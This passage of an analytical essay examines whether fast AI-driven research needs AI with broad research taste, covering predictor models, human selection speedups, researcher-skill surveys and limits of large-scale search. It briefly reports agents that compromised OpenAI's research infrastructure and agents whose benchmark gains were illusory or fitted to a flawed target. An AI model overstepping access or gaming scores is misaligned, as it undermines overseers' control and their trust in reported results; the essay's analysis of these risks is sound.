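Most of these predictors started as general language models, trained on far more than AI research. That broader training seems to matter. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the same further training they gave GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research.

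The predictors' broad pretraining is a good objection to calling them narrow, but a weaker objection to using them. Broad pretraining doesn't make a system a general AI researcher. After training, Mule and colleagues' simplest model only predicts which of two ideas will win. Anyone can download the model it started from, so a lab could build such a predictor long before it had a general AI researcher. A lab with enough records from the same setup can instead use ridge regression, which needs no pretraining.

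Broad knowledge helps most when the setup changes, as the Muon example shows. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about knowledge than as a claim that the system must be able to do everything a researcher does.

### What past papers leave out

Published papers are a biased sample of research. Authors rarely publish an idea that failed, and they usually report that their own method beat the alternatives. Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper's comparisons, so a predictor could do well by recognizing which idea was the authors' own. They tested for shortcuts, which makes this less likely, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out every such cue. *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns chemists that predictions may be unreliable when data are scarce or systematically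 biased.

A lab's own records avoid much of this problem because they include failures, but they cover only the kinds of experiment the lab chose to run. If its researchers never tried a stopping rule from medical trials, a ridge regression fitted to those records would have no data on it, though a language model might have learned about the rule from other text.

Records also go out of date, as Sourbut's account of taste predicts, so a predictor needs new results to stay useful, though it doesn't have to run the experiments itself. The labs that run the most experiments could therefore end up with the best predictors, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* warns that this could concentrate advantage among organizations with large archives.

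## The case that people can keep choosing the experiments

In every example so far, people supplied at least the measure of success, and perhaps they can keep doing so. On this view, no AI needs broad research taste, because people decide what the research is for while specialized systems propose, rank and run the experiments.

### Research as a set of services

Drexler (2019) worked out the fullest version of this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He started from how people make AI systems, through research and development, and from what those systems do, which is provide services such as translating a document or tuning a training recipe. Each service has a bounded task and a goal set by people. Earlier writing on superintelligence had mostly imagined something like a single mind with its own goals.

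Research and development consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, so AI services can take them over one at a time. Some services would develop new services, and AI technology would speed up its own improvement without any single agent trying to make itself smarter. Agents would be one product among many, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress in themselves".

In the nine-language task, one service might suggest filters for the web pages, another might rank the suggestions, and others might write the code, run it and check whether the training data included test pages. People would decide that Zulu and Basque matter and that the average error is a fair measure of progress, and the filtering service could suggest filters without any information about why they care about Zulu.

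This answers much of premise 3. A collection of services can be broad even if each one is narrow, and people can notice that a measure is wrong and change it. This answer works less well for anomalies. If the error on Basque suddenly halves, the service that detects this has to alert somebody who can stop the other services from building on the result.

In 2023 Drexler thought the services model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. A lab today could run all of those services on one general language model. Drexler wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in June 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". A general model can be a service if it gets a bounded task each time. But if the same model can fill every role, the instructions people give it may be all that separates the services from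 a general AI researcher.

### What human selection costs in speed

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days and people spend two of them choosing the experiment. Even if everything else becomes instant, the cycle is at most five times as fast (the same figure as AI 2027's for a superhuman coder, which came from different guesses). The same arithmetic limited faster coding in premise 1, and in computing it is known as Amdahl's law. If people's share of the original time is *s* and everything else becomes *k* times faster, then

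speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

The limit rises quickly if people choose only the directions and leave individual experiments to tools. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which gives a rough range for its share of elapsed time, though the two may differ.

| What people still choose | Share of the original cycle | Speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | Speedup if the rest is instant |
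|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment | 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| Directions only, high estimate | 9% | 5.5 | 11 |
| Directions only, low estimate | 2% | 8.5 | 50 |

People's share of the work can be smaller still. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, each agent got one vague starting direction and then worked for about 90 hours. If a person took an hour to write each direction, people's share would be about 1%, and the limit on the speedup would be about 91 times.

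These limits apply to a chain of experiments in which each choice depends on the previous result. A team can often choose its next experiment while the current one is running, and a lab can have many teams on separate lines of work. Adding people can therefore increase the number of experiments, though it can't shorten a single chain.

The assumption that everything else becomes instant also overstates how much automation would speed up the cycle. If five of the other eight days are training time, perfect coding agents would only cut the cycle from ten days to seven. For the largest tests, human deliberation adds relatively little delay, since a week spent deciding on a three-month training run adds about 8% to the time it takes.

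So premise 2 partly weakens the case for taking selection away from people. It applies best to experiments near the frontier, which cost too much to waste, but a lab can most easily wait for a person to choose those. People can't pick five-minute experiments one by one, but a lab can run hundreds of them without much judgment. Human selection is weakest for the experiments in between, which might take an hour or two each and cost too much to run in bulk. A ranking model could help most with these.

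### Who leads the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies already divide research roughly this way, although agents do more of it every month. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, put the share of the company's AI research and development work led by Claude at about 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

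IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news article, describes how Anthropic measured AI's involvement in its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each one on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

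On that scale, AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated, which is one level below leading, on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the danger of moving from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the definition of leading doesn't require AI to make those decisions, since Claude could lead every task on the list while people wrote every high-level instruction.

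Claude models did the rating, so the ratings may reflect Anthropic's optimism about Claude or a separate bias in Claude's favor. The rise since February could also overstate the improvement, because even a modest one can move many similar tasks past the same threshold at once.

OpenAI found that its research organization went from less than one agent-workday per human workday before June 2026 to 3.1 in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. It also found that high-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence about who decides, because an agent could choose a research program in a paragraph and then write a million words of code. OpenAI gives better evidence when it says directly that people set priorities, choose ideas, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

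People outside the labs divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If the same is true in AI research, better agents could make people who choose experiments well more valuable for a while.

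### How fast this arrangement has gone

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that AI is probably the main reason they are still improving that quickly.

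Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' labor for capabilities to improve twice as fast through software alone. Software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes to capabilities. If labor and experiment compute matter equally to better software, the labor speedup has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

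These figures allow a rough check on human selection. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast, the parts of their work that AI has not sped up took at most a tenth of their time before. People at Anthropic would then already be spending much less time on each choice than in the 20% example, or AI would be helping them choose. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower guess, that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress. A fivefold speedup would fit the 20% example only if all the work besides choosing experiments took no time.

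The required speedup is lower still if Anthropic also bought more experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Tripling progress through labor alone takes about 7.4 times the labor, but three times is enough if compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once compute growth is counted. On any of these estimates, a lab can roughly double its pace while people still set the directions. None of them shows how fast a lab could go before people became the main obstacle.

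### Competition and the handover

The main objection to relying on people is that a lab gains by handing over selection as soon as AI does it better, and its rivals will do so if it doesn't. The gain can even come before AI is better. Suppose a person needs *h* days to choose an experiment, the rest of the cycle takes *m* days, and an AI chooses instantly but its experiments are worth only *q* times as much. Handing over speeds up progress if

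*q* > *m* ÷ (*h* + *m*)

If a person spends two days choosing an experiment and the other work takes eight days, the AI's choices have to be at least 80% as good as the person's. If agents cut the other work to half a day, 20% is enough. So as coding agents improve, it becomes more tempting to accept mediocre choices from an AI.

But a lab gets this gain only if it has spare compute, because in the half-day example the AI would run five experiments in the time people take to run one. If the lab's computers are already busy, choosing faster only makes the queue longer, and people should keep choosing until the AI's choices are as good as theirs. For a three-month training run that takes people a week to decide on, the AI's choices would have to be about 93% as good as people's before it should take over, even with spare compute. Competition also gives a lab whose agents stall a reason to switch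 its spending back to people.

Drexler replies that a general agent offers no compelling advantage over services. Both have to perform much the same functions, organized differently, and separate services give people more opportunities to keep the system safe. A lab under pressure could use a ranking service to choose experiments and get most of the speed without building an agent that runs the whole project.

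This is a good reply to the claim that competition leads to a general AI researcher, but it does little to show that people would keep choosing the experiments, because a ranking service would replace them just as an agent would. Once a lab adds a service that chooses research problems, the services together may be able to do all the cognitive work of a human researcher, which would make them a general AI researcher built from parts.

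An agent may also have a commercial advantage over services. Its owner could give it an open-ended instruction, such as to make money or to improve the next model, and supervise it very little. Services can do the same productive work, but somebody has to keep deciding what to ask for, and a busy owner might pay a lot to avoid that.

Labs sometimes accept slower research to keep control. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week about 85% of the computing that Astra lost was being used for other models. People could still stop a particular line of work, but they remained under pressure to use the computers. A lab where people chose the experiments would face the same pressure whenever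 computers sat idle until someone decided what to run.

Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An agreement to keep people choosing the experiments would also be hard to verify. An inspector can measure computing power much more easily than they can tell whether a person made a decision or just approved an AI's suggestion.

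### Whether labs will build one anyway

Labs may build a general AI researcher even if fast progress doesn't require one. Drexler's account of AI services and the speed calculations are relevant to whether one is required, which depends on how research works. Labs' decisions will also depend on cost, competition and what developers want.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes it will lower the cost of advanced AI and help with safety research. Neither of these reasons for building one depends on people being unable to choose experiments.

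It could happen sooner at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd from the company's automation figures. In it, Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over setting directions about as fast as it took over the tasks Claude already leads, most of which probably have clearer goals.

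OpenAI plans for its automated researcher to work under human supervision. A lab could therefore have a system with excellent research taste and still let people choose the problems. The lab would lose some speed under this policy, but could change the policy much faster than it could develop a new AI system.

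## How much taste varies among human researchers

In the AI Futures Model, a researcher whose taste is at the 99.9th percentile would get 3.7 times as much progress from the same computers as the median researcher. A lab of a thousand researchers would have only one or two people that good. If the true figure were 1.2, almost anyone at the lab could choose experiments nearly as well as the best person there. By the model's formula, a lab of median researchers could then match a lab of the very best with about a third more experiment compute, instead of 7.5 times as much. That would weaken Premise 1, that choosing experiments limits progress once coding takes little effort.

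Judgment could still be valuable even if the spread is small. Everyone at a frontier lab has years of training and has passed a demanding hiring process, so they could all have similar taste and still choose experiments far better than a random search would. They could also all be worse at it than a machine might be. The spread only shows how much a lab gains by replacing a typical human chooser with an excellent one.

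### The surveys behind the 3.7

The 3.7 comes mostly from asking people. In one survey, 12 respondents compared top researchers with researchers at the median and at the 90th percentile. Lifland, one of the forecasters, tells readers to be very cautious with the results. With only 12 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median is wide, running from about the third-lowest answer to the third-highest.

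Answers to questions like this can vary widely. In the survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for AI 2027, five people from frontier companies estimated the speedup from 30 fast copies of every employee. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 times to 20 times.

It also matters how many researchers a respondent has in mind. Suppose someone answers that the top researcher is 3.7 times as good as the median. The best of 1,000 people is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the median, while the best of 100 is only 2.51 above it. The 99.9th percentile is 3.09 above it. On the model's lognormal curve, a researcher at that percentile would therefore have

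3.7^(3.09/3.24) ≈ 3.5 times the median's taste if the respondent pictured 1,000 people, or

3.7^(3.09/2.51) ≈ 5.0 times if the respondent pictured 100.

The second figure is close to 5.3, the point at which better taste alone would make each doubling of AI capability come faster than the last. So the same answer can imply quite different takeoffs, depending on a detail the respondent may not have considered.

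Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends, conducted from November 2024 to March 2025, gave a similar result. The estimated gap between a company of top researchers and one of median researchers was 3.25 times for choosing experiments and 6.25 times for all skills together. If the overall gap is the gap in choosing experiments multiplied by the gap in all other skills, the latter is about 1.9 times. This suggests the respondents thought the best researchers stood out more for their choice of experiments than for their engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times overall before they saw the answers.

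Nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as its best researcher, so the respondents had to imagine one. They also had to separate good choices from good engineering in colleagues who do both.

Both figures describe people frontier companies have already hired. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at such a company has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and possibly 10 times. If so, the best people at these companies would have roughly 10 to 30 times the taste of a typical AI researcher. Hiring also removes the weakest candidates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say salaries suggest a much smaller gap below a company's median than above it. A lognormal curve has equal ratios above and below the median, so it may fit a frontier lab poorly.

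The surveys are even less informative about the most extreme talent. Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, somebody on one of them would have about ten times the taste of today's best researchers. Under the newer model's curve, a one-in-a-billion researcher would be about 6 standard deviations above the median, and so only about 3.4 times as good as a one-in-a-thousand researcher.

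### How luck can look like taste

People judge their colleagues partly by results, and results include luck. Suppose 1,000 researchers have exactly the same taste, and each runs ten experiments with a 20% chance of success. The chance that a given researcher has exactly *k* successes is

C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* experiments out of ten. The average is two successes. About 107 researchers will have none, and about six will have six or more. The luckiest will probably have six or seven, which looks like at least a threefold advantage over the average even though there is no difference in taste at all.

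If all of them ran another ten experiments, the researcher who did best last year would still be expected to have two successes. Longer records help separate skill from luck. With 100 experiments each, the luckiest researcher would have about 34 successes, or 1.7 times the average of 20. With 1,000 each, the luckiest would have about 1.2 times the average.

Few researchers have chosen 100 comparable experiments, and hardly anyone has chosen even ten near-frontier training runs. So track records are least informative about the decisions where, according to premise 2, good judgment matters most.

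Real records vary more than this kind of luck would explain. The physicist William Shockley counted publications at research laboratories for a 1957 paper, *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. Output was roughly lognormally distributed, and a few people published many times as much as their typical colleague.

Shockley's explanation was that publishing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, including thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting through revisions. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish 1.5^8, or about 26 times as much. The first three abilities named here belong to research taste, and a 50% advantage in those alone would give 1.5³, or about 3.4 times as much. The 50% is only an illustration, so the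 resemblance to the survey figures is coincidental. But the calculation shows that modest gaps in many skills, most of which have little to do with choosing experiments, can produce a huge gap in output.

A paper count also ignores how good the papers are. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied citations in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) and found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications. That is what one would expect if luck decided which paper became the hit. Yet luck alone didn't fit the data, because some scientists' papers did consistently better than others'. The model that fit was

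impact of a paper = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is a personal factor that stays about the same throughout a career.

Biomedical research gives a rough idea of how large the stable part is. *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)* proposes a citation measure that adjusts for citation rates in each paper's field, and compares principal investigators' scores for 2003–2006 and 2007–2010. The correlation was 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. Of the investigators who started in the top fifth, 47% had left it by the second period, compared with the 80% expected if the ranking were pure luck.

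With a correlation of 0.61, an investigator whose papers had ten times the median impact in one period would on average have about four times the median (10^0.61) in the next. If luck affects people's impressions of their colleagues as much as it affects these citation records, a perceived 3.7-fold advantage would correspond to a real one of about 2.2-fold. Their impressions may be more accurate, because colleagues see more than citations.

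Even the stable part reflects more than taste. Investigators usually keep the same laboratory, grants and collaborators from one period to the next, and well-known investigators attract citations whatever their papers contain. The citation rate of the journals they published in was more stable than their own adjusted scores, with a correlation of 0.76. Citation records therefore show that some scientists do persistently better work, but not how much of that comes from choosing better experiments.

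### Why pay exaggerates the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite salaries as evidence that researchers differ widely in how well they select experiments. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at frontier labs earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps more than a hundred times as much as an average AI postdoc.

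Epoch AI argues that pay gaps like these could arise even if the best researchers were only slightly better than the rest. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It requires that one person's work reaches a large market and that a larger number of less able people isn't a good substitute for that person. For example, Usain Bolt won the 100-meter final at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds and got nearly all the attention, and no number of slower runners could have replaced him.

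AI research seems to meet both conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so one improvement to the model can reach all of them. A lab can run only a limited number of large experiments, no matter how many people it hires to suggest them.

Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns something useful from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they all learn the same two things.

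Suppose each insight is worth $40 million a year to the lab, and very good researchers are common enough that the lab can hire one for $1 million. The lab could then justify paying the superstar up to $41 million, so someone 1.5 times as good could earn 41 times as much. If each insight were worth $99 million, the superstar could earn 100 times as much, with no change in anyone's ability.

This depends on the very good researchers all having the same blind spots. If each had an independent 20% chance of learning something from any given experiment, two of them would expect to learn from 10 × (1 − 0.8²), or 3.6 experiments, more than the superstar's three. The lab could then replace the superstar with two people for $2 million. Anthropic's agents made more progress when each started in a different direction, which suggests that this kind of diversity can help a lot.

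Very high pay is therefore better evidence for something like premise 2 than for a wide spread in taste. It suggests labs don't believe they can replace their best people with a larger number of good ones. But the same pay is compatible with a quality gap of 1.5 times or 100 times.

Labs may also be paying top researchers for things other than judgment. These researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many manage teams. Labs that think they are in a race for an enormous prize may also pay heavily for a tiny improvement in their chances. Epoch AI adds that labs might be wrong about how much researcher quality matters.

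The distinction also affects takeoff forecasts. If a hundredfold pay gap reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, an AI as good as the best researcher would speed up research far more than one as good as the average researcher. If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap, the best researchers could be only slightly better than average. Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely much on this point, but the AI Futures Model uses the spread of taste among human researchers to set the scale for AI taste.

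### Testing judgment directly

A more direct approach is to ask experts which ideas are good and then carry the ideas out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) with 43 ideas for new ways to prompt language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already scored every idea from its written description.

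Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to test and write up as a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with each idea. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10, and the correlation between the ideas' scores before and after testing.

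| Measure | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure in the first reviews and lower in the later ones. The later differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' did. A lab that had used the first reviews to decide what to run would have favored the AI ideas and probably gained nothing from doing so.

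The correlations cast even more doubt on expert judgment, because within each group, the ideas that reviewers liked best beforehand did hardly any better than the others. Many reviewers had scored an idea on the assumption that it would work, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". After seeing the results, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned before.

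These correlations are very uncertain because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval for the overall score of the human ideas runs from about −0.32 to 0.57, so the reviewers' judgment could have been moderately good. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which lowers a correlation even when both rounds of reviews are partly right. All the ideas were for prompting methods that one person could test within three months, which leaves out most of what a frontier lab chooses between.

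The people who wrote the human ideas may have shown better judgment than the reviewers. Their ideas kept nearly all of their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after being tested, and were easier to carry out as written. Six of the AI ideas called for people, often experts or native speakers, to evaluate the model's output, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Proposing an idea that holds up in an experiment may be a different skill from recognizing one on paper.

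A rough calculation relates judgments like these to the taste multiplier. Suppose a researcher runs the most promising-looking of 16 candidate ideas, and an idea's value doubles with each standard deviation. As with the ranking models, a researcher whose predictions correlate with the results at *r* picks an idea *r* times as far above the mean as a perfect judge would.

| Correlation between predictions and results | Chosen idea, in standard deviations above the mean | Typical value compared with the median idea |
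|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.16 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 3.4 |

Under these assumptions, even a perfect judge would do only 3.4 times as well as someone choosing at random, so differences in judging a fixed list can't explain a 3.7-fold gap between the best researchers and typical ones. The gap could be that large if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, or if the best researchers start with better ideas. If an idea's value tripled with each standard deviation, for example, a perfect judge would do about 7 times as well as someone choosing at random. The 3.7 figure therefore depends partly on how unequal ideas are, which none of the surveys measured.

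The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested how much one judge differs from another in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), though in behavioral science. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity, would affect people's effort on a simple typing task. The average of the forecasts was close to the real results and beat 96% of the experts. Citations, academic rank and field didn't predict who would forecast well.

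If AI research works the same way, a lab could get excellent judgment by averaging the opinions of many ordinary researchers instead of finding a rare person with outstanding taste, but only if the researchers' errors differ. On the harder pairs of AI ideas that Wen and colleagues used, a majority vote of five researchers was right about half the time, no better than chance.

Forecasting how hard people will press keys for an extra cent also differs from choosing a research direction. The experts in that study all got the same list of 15 treatments, but a researcher's reputation might come from thinking of a treatment that wasn't on the list.

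### Whether taste carries over to new topics

The surveys treat each researcher's taste as a single quantity. If taste depends heavily on the topic, the researcher who is best at choosing training data may be ordinary at choosing reinforcement learning experiments, and a lab would need a different expert for each.

Scientists who change topics tend to have less success. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work had. This pivot penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and among researchers who switched to studying COVID-19. It has grown over the past five decades.

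Specialists have a corresponding advantage. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* follows individual researchers over time, so fixed differences in talent between them don't affect the result. When a researcher became more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers received about 25% more citations on average. The benefit was smaller for experienced researchers, but specializing did no harm at any career stage in the data.

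Losing good judgment is only one possible reason for the penalty, since a newcomer also lacks collaborators, technical skills and a reputation in the field. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper, suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might also explain some of it.

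Part of the penalty for changing fields appears before researchers have any expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral programs are less likely to admit applicants from other disciplines. A recommendation from somebody who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage, so much of it may come from how evaluators see outsiders. But the outsiders who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional research. This is some evidence against the hope that outsiders make up for their mistakes with an occasional brilliant idea from their old field, such as a stopping rule borrowed from medical trials.

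Experienced scientists may be able to use more of what they have learned when they switch topics. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than others during roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more than others after that. They may have learned habits that work in any field. They may also have large teams whose members already know the new topic, or enough security to take a risk, and the correlation alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

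Suppose the correlation between people's taste in two topics is 0.5. Someone with 3.7 times the median taste in one topic, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the median in the other. Their taste in that second topic would be 3.7^0.5, or about 1.9, times the median. Nobody has measured this correlation within AI research, where topics may be more similar than the fields in these studies.

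Human researchers are general in that they can learn a new field and eventually judge its experiments well. At any given time, though, their best judgment is probably limited to a much smaller area. A frontier lab gets its breadth by employing many people who each know a few topics, and premise 3 requires a single system to have more breadth than most of those people. Mule and colleagues' trained predictors did much worse outside the fields they had learned from, but an expert on training data who had to choose speech synthesis experiments next week might do worse too.

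## Where large-scale search stops working

Even good researchers tend to judge unfamiliar topics poorly, so a lab might prefer to test as many ideas as it can and choose among them based on the results. This worked for autoresearch and for Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents. In both cases, each trial required few resources, the score was easy to measure, and a language model could think of the improvements. Search does much worse when any of these conditions is missing.

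### When the score misleads

Suppose a lab tests *n* ideas on a proxy score and keeps the winner. As with a ranking model's top pick, if the score's correlation with true value is *r*, then on average

true value of the winner = *r* × expected best of *n*

with both in standard deviations above the average idea.

| Trials | Correlation | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
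| 10 | 0.9 | 1.54 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 |

A lab gets better results from ten trials with a good proxy than from a thousand with a poor one. If the poor proxy has a correlation of 0.3 with the true outcome, the lab would need about 300,000 trials to match those ten.

Noise is the easiest cause of a poor proxy to fix. If luck moves a single run's score *s* times as much as the real differences between ideas do, and the lab averages *k* runs of each idea, then

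*r* = 1 ÷ √(1 + *s*²/*k*)

When *s* is 3, one run per idea gives a correlation of 0.32 and eight runs give 0.69. A lab with 1,000 runs could test 1,000 ideas once each and expect a winner about 1.0 standard deviation above average. If it tested 125 ideas eight times each, it could expect a winner about 1.8 standard deviations above average.

Some of the improvements AI agents appear to find aren't real. In July, METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR reran their final programs, neither was faster than the starting program. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, mention that autoresearch's successful changes included new random seeds, which can't improve a training recipe.

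A search can also find ideas that score well only because the score is flawed, so running more trials can make the winner worse. In METR's test, one of GPT-5.5's changes froze part of the model once the error was very close to the target. The competition's maintainer would have rejected the change as brittle because it was fitted so closely to that exact target. Suppose one idea in a thousand gets a top score through a flaw like this. A lab that tests ten ideas has a 1% chance of including at least one of them, while a lab that tests a thousand has a 63% chance.

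### From small runs to large ones

Repeating a small run doesn't help if small and large models need different things. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how much past progress would have shown up in small tests. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main changes on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. With published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, the total was still below a hundredfold.

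Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the difference. They compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, using models of at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 352. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

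The figure of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation, and a slightly different slope would change it a lot. But a search only has to rank ideas, and the Transformer was already well ahead in the small runs. A lab relying on small tests would have picked it, though it would have underestimated its advantage.

The correction to early scaling advice is a better example of what small tests can miss. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding relatively little data as training runs grew. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that data and model size should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. The two recommendations perform about equally well at those sizes, so more tests there would not have revealed the mistake.

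Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt small models but help large ones, though they don't have an example. A search that scales up only the algorithms that do best in small tests would discard these in the first round, so it is also hard to tell how many exist.

Small runs are a better guide to ordinary improvements. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several post-2017 changes together, including newer activation functions and position encodings, the loss in efficiency was nearly the same at every size they tested. But gains measured separately do not simply multiply. The changes they measured one at a time, including the switch from the LSTM, would have given a 21.7-fold gain if their effects multiplied, but together they gave only 7.9-fold. This is a problem for a lab that hopes to make up for weak judgment by combining hundreds of small improvements.

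*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Labs were rapidly increasing their compute, so they may have chosen to develop algorithms that suit large scales. If so, the pattern partly reflects that choice and is weaker evidence that the best ideas can't be found in small runs.

One remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows, as the Transformer's did between 7.9 and 29. However, the lab can then test fewer ideas with the same compute.

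### What large tests cost

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 compute spending at about $50 billion, including the compute that serves users. Suppose a fifth of that, $10 billion, goes to experiments, and a frontier training run costs $1 billion. The lab could then afford ten full-size tests or many more small ones. The last column shows how closely small-test results must correlate with full-size results for the lab to do better with small tests, assuming the lab keeps only the best idea.

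| Size of each test | Tests for $10 billion | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | 10 | – |
| One tenth | 100 | 0.61 |
| One thousandth | 10,000 | 0.40 |
| One millionth | 10 million | 0.29 |

These thresholds are surprisingly low. Even a mediocre small test is a better use of the money than ten full-size ones, as long as the lab has enough ideas to test. This weakens premise 2, that more experiments can't make up for worse choices, because a lab can usually avoid the cost of near-frontier tests.

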